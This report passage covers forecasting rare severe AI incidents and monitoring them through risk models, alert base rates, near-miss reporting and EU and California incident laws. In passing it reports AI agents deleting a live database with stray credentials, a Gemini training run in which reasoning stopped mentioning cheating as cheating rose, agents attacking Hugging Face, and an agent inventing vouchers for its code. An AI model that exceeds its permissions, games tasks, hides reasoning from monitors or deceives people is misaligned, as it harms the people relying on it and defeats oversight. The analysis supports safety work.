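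### From small losses to large ones

Severe incidents are so rare that a forecaster usually has to extrapolate from smaller ones. If losses follow a power law with tail exponent α, losses 100 times as large are rarer by a factor of 100^α. That factor is about 25 when α is 0.7, the value Maillart and Sornette measured for data breaches, and 1,000 when α is 1.5. The table applies both exponents to the 20 losses in the example, assuming that use stays the same.

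| Size of loss | Expected per year if α is 0.7 | Expected per year if α is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $1 million | 20 | 20 |
| Above $100 million | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Above $10 billion | 0.03 | 0.00002 |

A loss above $100 million would happen about every 15 months with the lower exponent and every 50 years with the higher one. This 40-fold gap grows to about 1,600-fold for losses above $10 billion.

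Existing data can't close this gap, because nobody has measured the exponent for AI harm. Even if the forecaster knew the size of all 20 losses and estimated an exponent of 1.1 from them, the 95% range would be about 0.6 to 1.6. With 100 losses and an estimate of 1, the range would be 0.8 to 1.2, which still leaves a sixfold gap. By comparison, a count of 20 is consistent with a true average of 12 to 31, which is only a 2.5-fold gap.

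A forecaster can narrow the gap between the forecasts by starting from larger losses, which people are also more likely to report. Losses above $100 million are 5 times rarer than losses above $10 million if α is 0.7, and 32 times rarer if it is 1.5, so the forecasts differ only sixfold. But a record with 20 losses above $1 million would contain about four above $10 million if α is 0.7, and probably one or none if it is 1.5. The forecast would therefore depend less on the exponent, but the small number of losses would make their frequency harder to estimate.

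### How close did each failure come?

Nuclear disasters are rare, so regulators learn about them from records of smaller failures. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has analysed such failures at reactors and calculated how close each one came to damaging the core.

The analyst starts with a risk model of the plant, made of fault trees and event trees. After a failure, the analyst sets the probability of whatever failed to 1 and recalculates the chance of core damage. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) describes the result as an estimate of the defence that remained. The NRC uses two versions of this measure. When something disturbs the plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the chance that core damage would follow. When equipment was out of order but nothing disturbed the plant, they calculate how much the chance of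 core damage rose while the equipment was out.

If the equipment is out for T years, and core damage would happen f times a year without it, the chance of core damage in that period is

1 − e^(−f × T).

Suppose a failed pump raises f, the yearly frequency of core damage, from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 10,000 for three months. The chance of core damage in those months rises from 5 in a million to 25 in a million, an increase of 20 in a million. The NRC generally treats an event as a precursor if the increase is 1 in a million or more.

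The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission received 165 event reports in 2024. According to *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), analysts set aside 141 of them, found nine precursors among the other 24, and added a tenth for which the plant had filed no report. *Final ASP Analysis* (Hunter, 2025) describes one of the ten, in which a relief valve on the pressuriser at South Texas Project failed to open from the control room while the reactor was producing no power. The failure raised the chance of core damage by 3 in a million.

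More dramatic events were sometimes rated less risky. At the Waterford plant in Louisiana, a transformer fire badly damaged a second transformer, and the reactor shut down automatically. Analysts put the chance of core damage at 6 in a million. That was below the plant's threshold of 18 in a million for such disturbances, so the fire did not qualify as a precursor.

The method accounts for coincidences because analysts check what other equipment was out of service at the same time. In May 2024 an operator at Watts Bar in Tennessee wrongly closed a valve in one of two cooling systems while the other was down for maintenance. The operator reopened it four minutes later, and inspectors rated the event as having very low safety significance. It would have been much more dangerous if both systems had been out for weeks, because the risk grows with the duration T.

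A simple count of precursors would be misleading, because Hunter reports that two of the 74 in the decade to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk. The average risk of those two was about 67 times the average of the others. Both began with a loss of outside power.

An analyst could treat the PocketOS deletion in the same way, by assuming that an AI agent deletes a live database and then estimating how often the separate disaster backups would also fail. If they failed 1 time in 50, then 50 such deletions a year would imply one permanent loss a year on average, even if none had happened yet. But nobody has published that failure rate. *The fair reward problem* (2019) points out that nuclear power has mature, detailed risk models of individual plants, which most other industries lack.

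Sidhu and colleagues cite a possible first step by Simon Mylius, who used language models to infer causes from AI incident reports and arrange them in fault trees. This approach is limited because most of the reports contain nothing about how safeguards performed. Precursor analysis also provides little information about severity, because it stops at core damage. *The fair reward problem* recommends paying more attention to its consequences, which differ from site to site.

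### Building a risk model for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to build the missing risk model. Assessors examine what a system can do, which dangerous subjects its knowledge covers, what its tools and surroundings allow, and whom or what it could harm. For each of these aspects in turn, they imagine the highest level plausible for that system, hold the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm both from a system that does its task badly and from one that does the wrong thing very well. Then they trace a path from the system to each harm, rate its likelihood and severity in broad bands, and record their reasons.

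An assessor applying this method to PocketOS could have identified the danger even if no one knew about the stray token. They would have imagined the agent with the widest plausible access and asked what would happen if it could delete live data.

The probabilities are much less certain. Suppose assessors think that an agent meets an obstacle it can't resolve in 1% to 10% of tasks, looks for other credentials in 1% to 10% of those cases, and then deletes something important in 1% to 10% of those. Multiplying these three reasonable-looking ranges gives a combined probability between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, a thousandfold range.

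Engineers can often narrow such bands with failure rates for pumps and valves. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that this doesn't work for AI because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, new models may not fail as old ones did, and a system may fail in ways its designers never considered. They chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That choice is sensible for finding dangers, but it makes the method weak at forecasting how often they will occur.

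Raising one aspect at a time can also miss cases where two moderate conditions are dangerous only together. The framework has a separate step for interactions between aspects, but assessors can examine only a few of the possible combinations.

### Borrowing from a better record

Another option is to use the record of an older technology until AI has one of its own. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, gives the example of a company that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. The company wants to use AI-driven robots for the picking. It has no data on their failures, but data exist on how long conventional robots take to do it.

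The method assumes that the new robots usually behave like the old ones but have a small extra chance, ε, of an extreme failure:

P(time > t) = (1 − ε) × P(old time > t) + ε × P(extreme time > t).

Experts choose ε and the tail exponent of the extreme failures, and the company revises both as data arrive. It can then simulate all three stages with and without AI, including cases in which a delay at one stage causes trouble at the next, and compare the results. The company could not make that comparison using only a base rate for the AI robots.

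However, only the ordinary delays come from the borrowed record, and the experts still have to supply the extreme ones. Suppose ε is 1 in 1,000 and every extreme delay lasts at least an hour. The chance of a delay over 100 hours is then 1 in 25,000 if the exponent is 0.7 and 1 in a million if it is 1.5, the same 40-fold gap as before. Collecting 100 extreme delays to measure the exponent would take about 100,000 tasks, and the company might well replace the robots' software before then.

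Some summaries of losses can also miss rare, severe failures. Financial firms often use "value at risk", for example the loss they expect to exceed only 1% of the time. A failure that happens once in 1,000 tasks could ruin the company but hardly change that figure. Perrier also describes "expected shortfall", the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, which includes such failures. However, that average is infinite if the exponent is 1 or less.

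### What 272 experts expected

Experts can also estimate severity directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their answers.

For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause from 2025 to 2030, ranging from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The second-highest level, "severe", covered up to a million deaths or $10 billion in damage. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in damage, or a comparable harm such as the global collapse of democracy.

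The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity. "Business as usual" assumes no additional measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations" assumes cost-effective ones.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
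| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The narrow intervals around these averages describe uncertainty about the average, not about the future. If half the experts answered 1% and half answered 42%, the average would be 21.5%, and a larger panel would narrow the interval without settling who was right. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

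The survey's estimates can also include damage that builds up gradually, without a severe incident. According to MIT FutureTech, the question asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a risk over five years. In a pilot, the researchers had set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, but they raised it because some risks already exceeded that amount every year. Fraud costing $20 billion a year would reach the new threshold in five years without a single large incident.

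Averaging the five severity levels hides how much of the expected loss comes from the worst one. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a hypothetical risk with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, from the lowest level to the highest, and an average severity of 2.55. The catastrophic level contributes only about a tenth of that score. In dollars, however, it contributes at least $5 billion (5% of $100 billion), while the other levels together contribute at most about $1.5 billion.

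Specialists in AI risk may be too worried. Some had volunteered for the survey, and they rated only risks in their own fields. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but those were for a much stricter definition of catastrophe, about 800 million deaths, so the two sets of forecasts may conflict less than they seem to. With an exponent of 0.7, an event 800 times as large is about 108 times as rare, which would turn the survey's 21.5% into roughly 0.2%. With an exponent of 1.5, it would become about 0.001%, well below the tournaments' range. This comparison is very rough, since the survey's catastrophes need not involve deaths, but it shows that even expert forecasts can't be compared without an assumption about the tail.

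The survey is more useful for deciding which risks to study first than for forecasting incidents. Adding up its probabilities would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because one event could count under several risks.

### Can anyone check these models?

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists unsolved problems in building and testing such models, mainly for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. It draws on a workshop discussion among twenty-two specialists.

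The usual test of a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, as insurers do with floods. But the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Participants also doubted whether past incidents could be used to test these models, because sources give very different estimates of damage and often omit what the AI contributed. As attackers adopt AI for routine work, it also becomes harder to know how much damage they would have done without it.

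A few years without a large loss would help show which forecast is better for moderately large losses, but not for the largest. The earlier forecasts were 0.8 and 0.02 losses above $100 million a year. Four years without such a loss would have a 4% chance under the first forecast and a 92% chance under the second, so they would be good evidence for the second. For losses above $10 billion, the chances would be 88% and almost 100%, so four years without one would hardly distinguish the forecasts. Even the comparison at $100 million depends on the systems staying much the same for four years.

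Many models are also unstable, since small changes in uncertain inputs can produce large changes in the result. Most assume that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is seldom justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling every such link takes a lot of work, since five inputs have 10 pairs and ten inputs have 45.

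The workshop produced some partial tests. Researchers can vary each input to see which ones matter, or test one step of a scenario experimentally, for instance by measuring how much better novice hackers do with an AI model. They can also build several risk models on different assumptions. Two might give different estimates of the expected damage but still rank the same safeguard first, which would be enough to choose one.

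None of this shows that a model includes every important cause. Participants thought many current estimates were lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways things could go wrong. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe.

### What base rates are still good for

Base rates can help forecast some AI incidents. When OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave, using the previous model's rates worked as well on average as running a detailed simulation. Waymo's mileage records also gave a useful estimate of ordinary crashes. In both cases, the events were fairly common, the exposure was known and the conditions were similar to those in which the systems would be used.

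Base rates from past incidents can help forecast how often incidents will happen, but not how severe they will be. Even to forecast frequency, the conditions have to match those in which the rate was measured. AISI and Anthropic found rates of misbehaviour in hacking tests that differed almost 2,000-fold, so a forecaster who applied one organisation's rate to the other's tests would have been badly wrong.

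Engineers can sometimes limit severity even when statisticians can't estimate it. If an agent can spend at most $10,000 a day and can't reach any other account, its direct spending losses can't exceed $10,000 a day, whatever the tail exponent. This holds only if the limit works, which the one at Knight did not, and the limit covers only one agent. A faulty update to 1,000 such agents could still cause $10 million in losses in a day.

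### Writing the forecast down

Forecasters should state which systems, what period and how much use a forecast covers. They should also allow for unlisted causes that have not yet appeared in the record.

The forecaster should add this allowance for unlisted causes to the estimate rather than multiply the estimate by it, because an omitted cause can be a hundred times as likely as the listed ones, as in the example from Vesely and colleagues. The rule of three is one way to set the allowance. If five years of comparable use have passed without a loss above $100 million from an unlisted cause, such losses could still happen up to 3/5, or 0.6, times a year.

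For the example with 20 recorded losses above $1 million, and no change in use or reporting, the full calculation would look like this.

| Part of the forecast for next year | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Losses above $1 million | 12 | 31 |
| Share of these above $100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Losses above $100 million from causes like those in the record | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| Allowance for unlisted causes | 0 | 0.6 |
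| Total losses above $100 million | 0.01 | 1.8 |
| Chance of at least one | 1% | 84% |

The forecaster could then write: "We expect 12 to 31 losses above $1 million. The chance of at least one above $100 million is between 1% and 84%, mainly because we don't know how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger." Such a wide range is uncomfortable to publish, but giving only a single figure, such as 20%, would hide the assumption behind it.

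Someone who has to set a budget or an insurance premium may still need one number. Weighting exponents of 0.7, 1 and 1.5 equally gives an average of 0.34 losses per year above $100 million from causes like those in the record. Almost 80% of that comes from the 0.7 exponent, so the forecaster should state the weights along with the number.

The forecast should also list the changes that would make it obsolete. Workshop participants generally favoured revising a risk model when the evidence changes, such as when a developer releases a much more capable AI model, rather than only on a fixed schedule.

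## What to monitor when the trigger cannot be predicted

A company can prepare for severe incidents without predicting what will trigger them. For example, it can check what its agents have permission to delete. More generally, it can watch for bad outcomes, watch for precursors, track standing conditions, or limit how much damage one failure can do. The deletion of PocketOS's database shows how these four approaches differ.

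| Approach | What someone could have noticed or changed at PocketOS | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outcomes | Rental firms had no record of their bookings | After the loss | Severe incidents are too rare to show a trend |
| Precursors | Other agents had deleted data or ignored instructions | Months before | Most near misses lead to nothing worse |
| Standing conditions | A stored token had power over live data | Any time after Crane created it | Nobody checks for a condition that isn't on the list |
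| Limits on damage | The programming interface deleted data without a delay | When Railway designed it | Limits slow down ordinary work and can fail unnoticed |

### Bad outcomes

Monitoring outcomes doesn't require a theory of what might go wrong. Hugging Face detected the attack of July 2026 before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

The approach works well for frequent events, such as ordinary robotaxi crashes, but not for severe ones. Suppose a company has one severe incident every five years on average, and the rate then doubles. If the company treats four incidents in five years as a sign of trouble, it has only a 14% chance of noticing the change in the next five years.

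Companies usually monitor bad outputs because they are more common than severe harm. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of automatic checks. Fast filters screen a model's inputs and outputs, slower classifiers examine the conversations that the filters flag, and other programs periodically search the logs for failures that the fast filters can't detect. When the event being monitored is rare, nearly all the alerts from these layers are false.

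### One true alert in 1,050

Suppose 10 sessions in every million involve a severe failure. A monitor catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions. For each million sessions it produces

0.95 × 10 = 9.5 true alerts and 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 false ones.

About one alert in 1,050 is therefore true. At five minutes each, checking them all would take one person more than 100 working days. Someone who checks 100 alerts a day would come across a true one about every two weeks. People are bad at staying attentive in jobs like that, as the Tempe crash showed.

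A more sensitive monitor would hardly help. Even if it caught every severe session, only one alert in 1,001 would be true. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would make about one in 12 true. Rechecking every alert with a second monitor as accurate as the original would achieve about the same, provided the two monitors' errors are independent. If the second monitor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, only one alert in 560 would be true.

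A single alert is such weak evidence that dismissing it is usually correct, but several alerts together can be much stronger evidence. Suppose 1,000 sessions use the same software store in one day. False alarms should produce about ten alerts, and if they are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about 1 in 5 million. Thirty alerts would therefore mean that these sessions have something in common. The cause might be an attack or a harmless update that sets off the monitor. A reviewer who sees the alerts one at a time, with no information about the store, can't tell which and may not notice that there are thirty.

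Someone has to be able to compare alerts from different teams, find out what the sessions share, and stop the work if necessary. Nobody at OpenAI connected all the warnings of June and early July 2026 in time. This is harder when the evidence is spread over several companies. Sidhu and colleagues point out that partners, cloud providers and the developers who build on a model may each see only part of an incident.

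### Do minor accidents warn of severe ones?

Precursors are more common than severe incidents, so they should give more warning. The best-known version of this idea comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar ones caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. He thought they all had the same causes, so a factory that prevented the harmless accidents would also prevent the severe ones.

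The safety engineer Fred Manuele disputed both the ratio and the conclusion. Heinrich's original records have not survived, so nobody can check his figures. Even a correct ratio would not show that minor and severe accidents have the same causes. Suppose a chemical plant has 990 slips and falls a year, one of them severe, and ten gas leaks, two of them severe. Halving the slips and falls would cut total accidents by about half but severe ones by only a sixth.

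An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people in 2005. A panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had treated its low rate of personal injuries as evidence that the refinery's processes were safe, but preventing injuries such as falls had done little to prevent explosions.

Some evidence also supports Heinrich. In 2004 Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf published an analysis of 240 British railway incidents, ranging from near misses to deaths. Of the 21 types of cause they compared, only three differed significantly in frequency between levels of severity. This is moderate support for the idea that minor and severe incidents share causes, because with so few incidents per type, the comparison could easily have missed real differences.

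The two sides are partly talking about different things. Near misses often share causes with severe accidents of the same kind. For example, a stuck valve contributed to both the near miss at Davis-Besse and the accident at Three Mile Island. But Heinrich's critics are right that the total number of minor accidents is a poor guide to severe ones. The same seems to be true of AI, because Wang found that language models with similar accuracy can have very different rates of severe errors. A company that wants warning of deleted databases should count the deletions that someone stopped in time. A fall in the number of wrong dates in a chatbot's answers would be almost no evidence that the risk of a deleted database had fallen.

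### Does reporting near misses make accidents rarer?

In 1974, a near miss by one airline could have prevented a disaster if other airlines had learned of it. That December, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly after air traffic control cleared them for the approach. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's. In 1976, NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration so that pilots could report such mistakes with some protection from punishment.

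Fatal accidents have since become much rarer, but not only because of the reporting system. Around the same time, regulators required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, which directly addressed this kind of accident. Simulators, engines and navigation also improved. No comparable group of airlines went without near-miss reporting, so nobody can separate its effect from those of the other changes.

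Studies in other industries have had mixed results. Jones, Kirchsteiger and Bjerke reported in 1999 that at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian industrial company, injuries that kept people off work became less common as near-miss reporting increased. But the company was also working on safety in other ways, and most such injuries are far less serious than an explosion. In Finnish construction, Saloniemi and Oksanen found in 1998 that years with fewer non-fatal accidents tended to have more deaths. This may be because people sometimes report fewer accidents without working more safely.

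There is strong evidence that individual near-miss reports can describe the next accident, but only weak evidence that reporting near misses lowers the rate of severe accidents. A report helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. United's warning never reached TWA, and Kelley's memo never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The number of reports can rise because danger has increased or because people are reporting more honestly, and it will probably stay low if a company rewards managers for low numbers.

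### How training weakened a warning signal

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search this text for signs of trouble. If a model writes that it plans to cheat on a test, the monitor can detect the plan before any harm occurs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended this kind of monitoring but warned that the ability to do it might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their training decisions could damage it.

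Google reported such damage in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the model's reasoning during the run, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

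These figures show that a monitor could badly mislead a company. Suppose the model cheated 1,000 times at the start and, in line with the signs in its solutions, 1,260 times over the same amount of work at the end. A monitor that caught every open mention would have raised 888 alerts at the start and about 800 at the end. Cheating would have appeared to fall by about 10% when it had actually risen by about a quarter, and unmentioned cheating would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 cases to about 460.

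Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in the second run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The first run was small and not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The direction of the effect was not surprising, because Ezell and colleagues had already cited a 2025 study by Baker and others in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour. Google gave its result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

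A developer can notice this kind of loss only by measuring the same behaviour in another way. Google could do this because the solutions themselves contained signs of cheating. A developer can also regularly run the monitor on sessions in which people have already found cheating, and check that it still catches as many as before. Without such a check, the developer can't tell whether a drop in alerts comes from a safer model or a weaker monitor.

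### Tracking standing conditions

Standing conditions are easier to monitor than behaviour, because most of them last long enough for someone to check them. The contextual factors that Ezell and colleagues describe can serve as a first checklist. They include access to more tools than a task needs, tools that are sometimes unavailable, a tight limit on money or computing time, conflicting instructions, and tools whose errors the agent can't see. The experiments and the July tests add two more conditions to the checklist: tasks that an agent can't complete honestly, and places where agents can leave messages for one another.

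An inventory of this kind would probably have made AISI's July tests stand out, because all its other evaluations had fine-grained network controls. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies keep "risk-assumption registers", which list the assumptions behind their safety decisions. An entry that listed open internet access as "acceptable for current models" could have prompted AISI to review the decision when a new model arrived.

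The inventory can also show which conditions occur together. Suppose a company has 10,000 projects that use agents. In 20% of them the agent has excessive permissions, in 10% it sometimes gets impossible tasks, and in 10% nothing delays an irreversible action. If these conditions were independent, about 20 projects would have all three. If the same hurried teams tend to neglect all three, the number could be as high as 1,000. The company can count the ones with all three conditions and repair them first, even if it has no idea what might set off an incident in any of them.

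This approach is less prone to false alarms, since a token either has power over live data or doesn't. But dangerous conditions may be so common that people stop treating them as dangerous. Uber knew that its test cars had only one operator and that some operators used their phones. Recording those facts in an inventory would not have changed them, so someone has to decide beforehand which conditions, or combinations of them, will stop a project.

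The case for tracking conditions rests mainly on investigations and on experiments in which changing one condition greatly changed what agents did. This evidence gives good reason to expect tracking to work, but it doesn't compare companies that keep an inventory of conditions with companies that don't. An inventory made in January will also not include a tool that engineers connected in March, so the company should check again whenever someone changes an agent's model, tools, permissions or instructions.

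### Limiting the damage

Limits are the only one of the four approaches that can work when nobody has noticed anything. For a loss that grows steadily,

total loss = loss per minute × minutes until someone stops it.

Knight lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. Finding the fault sooner would have shortened the loss period, but Knight's engineers were already trying to do that. A working limit that held losses to $10,000 a minute would have kept the total to $450,000, even if the engineers had taken just as long.

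Limits matter most for failures that are hard to see. The silent failures that Paul and Nandy studied went undetected for 4.2 days on average. In that time, an agent that wrongly changed 100 customer records an hour would change about 10,000. To keep the number below 1,000, a company would have to limit the agent to about ten changes an hour or find the failure within ten hours.

The best direct evidence comes from Paul and Nandy's test system, in which cutting off failing components greatly reduced how far faults spread. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash also suggests that an independent brake would have prevented most of the harm, regardless of why Uber's software failed. Both results come from artificial tests of known faults. The simulated power grids are a reason for caution, because protection against single failures made cascades rare, but some of those that still occurred were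 very large.

A limit can also fail without anyone noticing. On any quiet day, Knight could have sent a harmless test order that exceeded its account limit and discovered that the limit did not stop orders. Companies that rely on a delay before deletion can test it by deleting a dummy database through every route an agent could use. At Railway, such a test would have shown that the delay worked in the dashboard but not in the API.

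The limits also need to cover agents that respond to incidents. Some engineers want AI agents to handle alerts and call a person only when they can't solve a problem. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to work in many cases but worries about the rest. An agent might try to repair a fault it doesn't understand, make it worse, and keep going while people try to separate the agent's effects from those of the original fault. This is a prediction, though Knight's engineers made much the same mistake when they removed the new code from the healthy servers. One compromise is to let agents investigate every alert but require a person's approval for any repair the agents can't reverse.

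### What companies must report

Companies can do most of this monitoring privately, but warnings that concern several companies have to reach someone outside them. Laws in the European Union and California now require developers to report some incidents, but both laws leave out most near misses.

The EU has separate rules for AI systems in high-risk uses and for the general-purpose models behind many products. For high-risk systems, Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". These are events that have led to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that this definition excludes near misses.

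The compliance deadline for companies has also changed. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a package of amendments. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) says the package mainly gave companies more time. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that it moved the deadline for most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act to December 2, 2027. If the delay extends to Article 73, providers of those systems won't have to report serious incidents until then.

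The rules for the most capable general-purpose models were not delayed. Under Article 55, their developers must track serious incidents and report them to the European AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers over such models on August 2, 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission accepts as a way to comply, sets the deadlines. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer must report a death or disruption even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused it. It must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

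A near miss with no serious incident after it does not require a report, but the final report on a serious incident must include any related patterns the developer has found, such as data on near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* defines incidents more broadly, to include near misses. The nine kinds of information that act legal lists do not include how much people used the model, so the AI Office could not calculate a rate from the reports alone. The code does require developers to follow news reports, research and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a way to report incidents, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) explains.

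California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They normally have 15 days, but if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. McGuireWoods (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation and notes that the office will publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027.

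Three of the law's four categories require actual harm. The fourth, which can include near misses, covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report such deception only if it happened outside a test designed to produce it and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agent in AISI's tests that invented people to vouch for its code would not qualify, because it was deceiving a stranger.

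Whether the attack on Hugging Face had to be reported depended on how each law defined a reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report it under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, which share a definition. The attack caused no physical injury and limited financial harm, and it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or shown a higher risk of catastrophe. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, concluded that the attack was reportable in the EU but that future incidents might not be. OpenAI did inform the AI Office. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and what they had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter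 #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

California may widen its AI rules. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, by November 16, ways to expand incident reporting. On November 18, the governor's office announced further steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Recommendations do not change SB 53 by themselves, and new California laws usually take effect the following January.

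Arnold and Llerena object that the present definition requires a developer to establish facts that often only an investigation could reveal, such as whether a model was deceptive. They would require a short report of anything unexpected that shows a safety failure or a dangerous new ability, even if it did no harm. For less urgent events, developers could send periodic reports and combine or anonymise them, which would reduce both the work and the incentive not to look for such events. This is a sensible way to include near misses, but it would bring in far more reports. An office that collected them would need people who could pick out the few that mattered. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysts do this now but could not before Three Mile Island.
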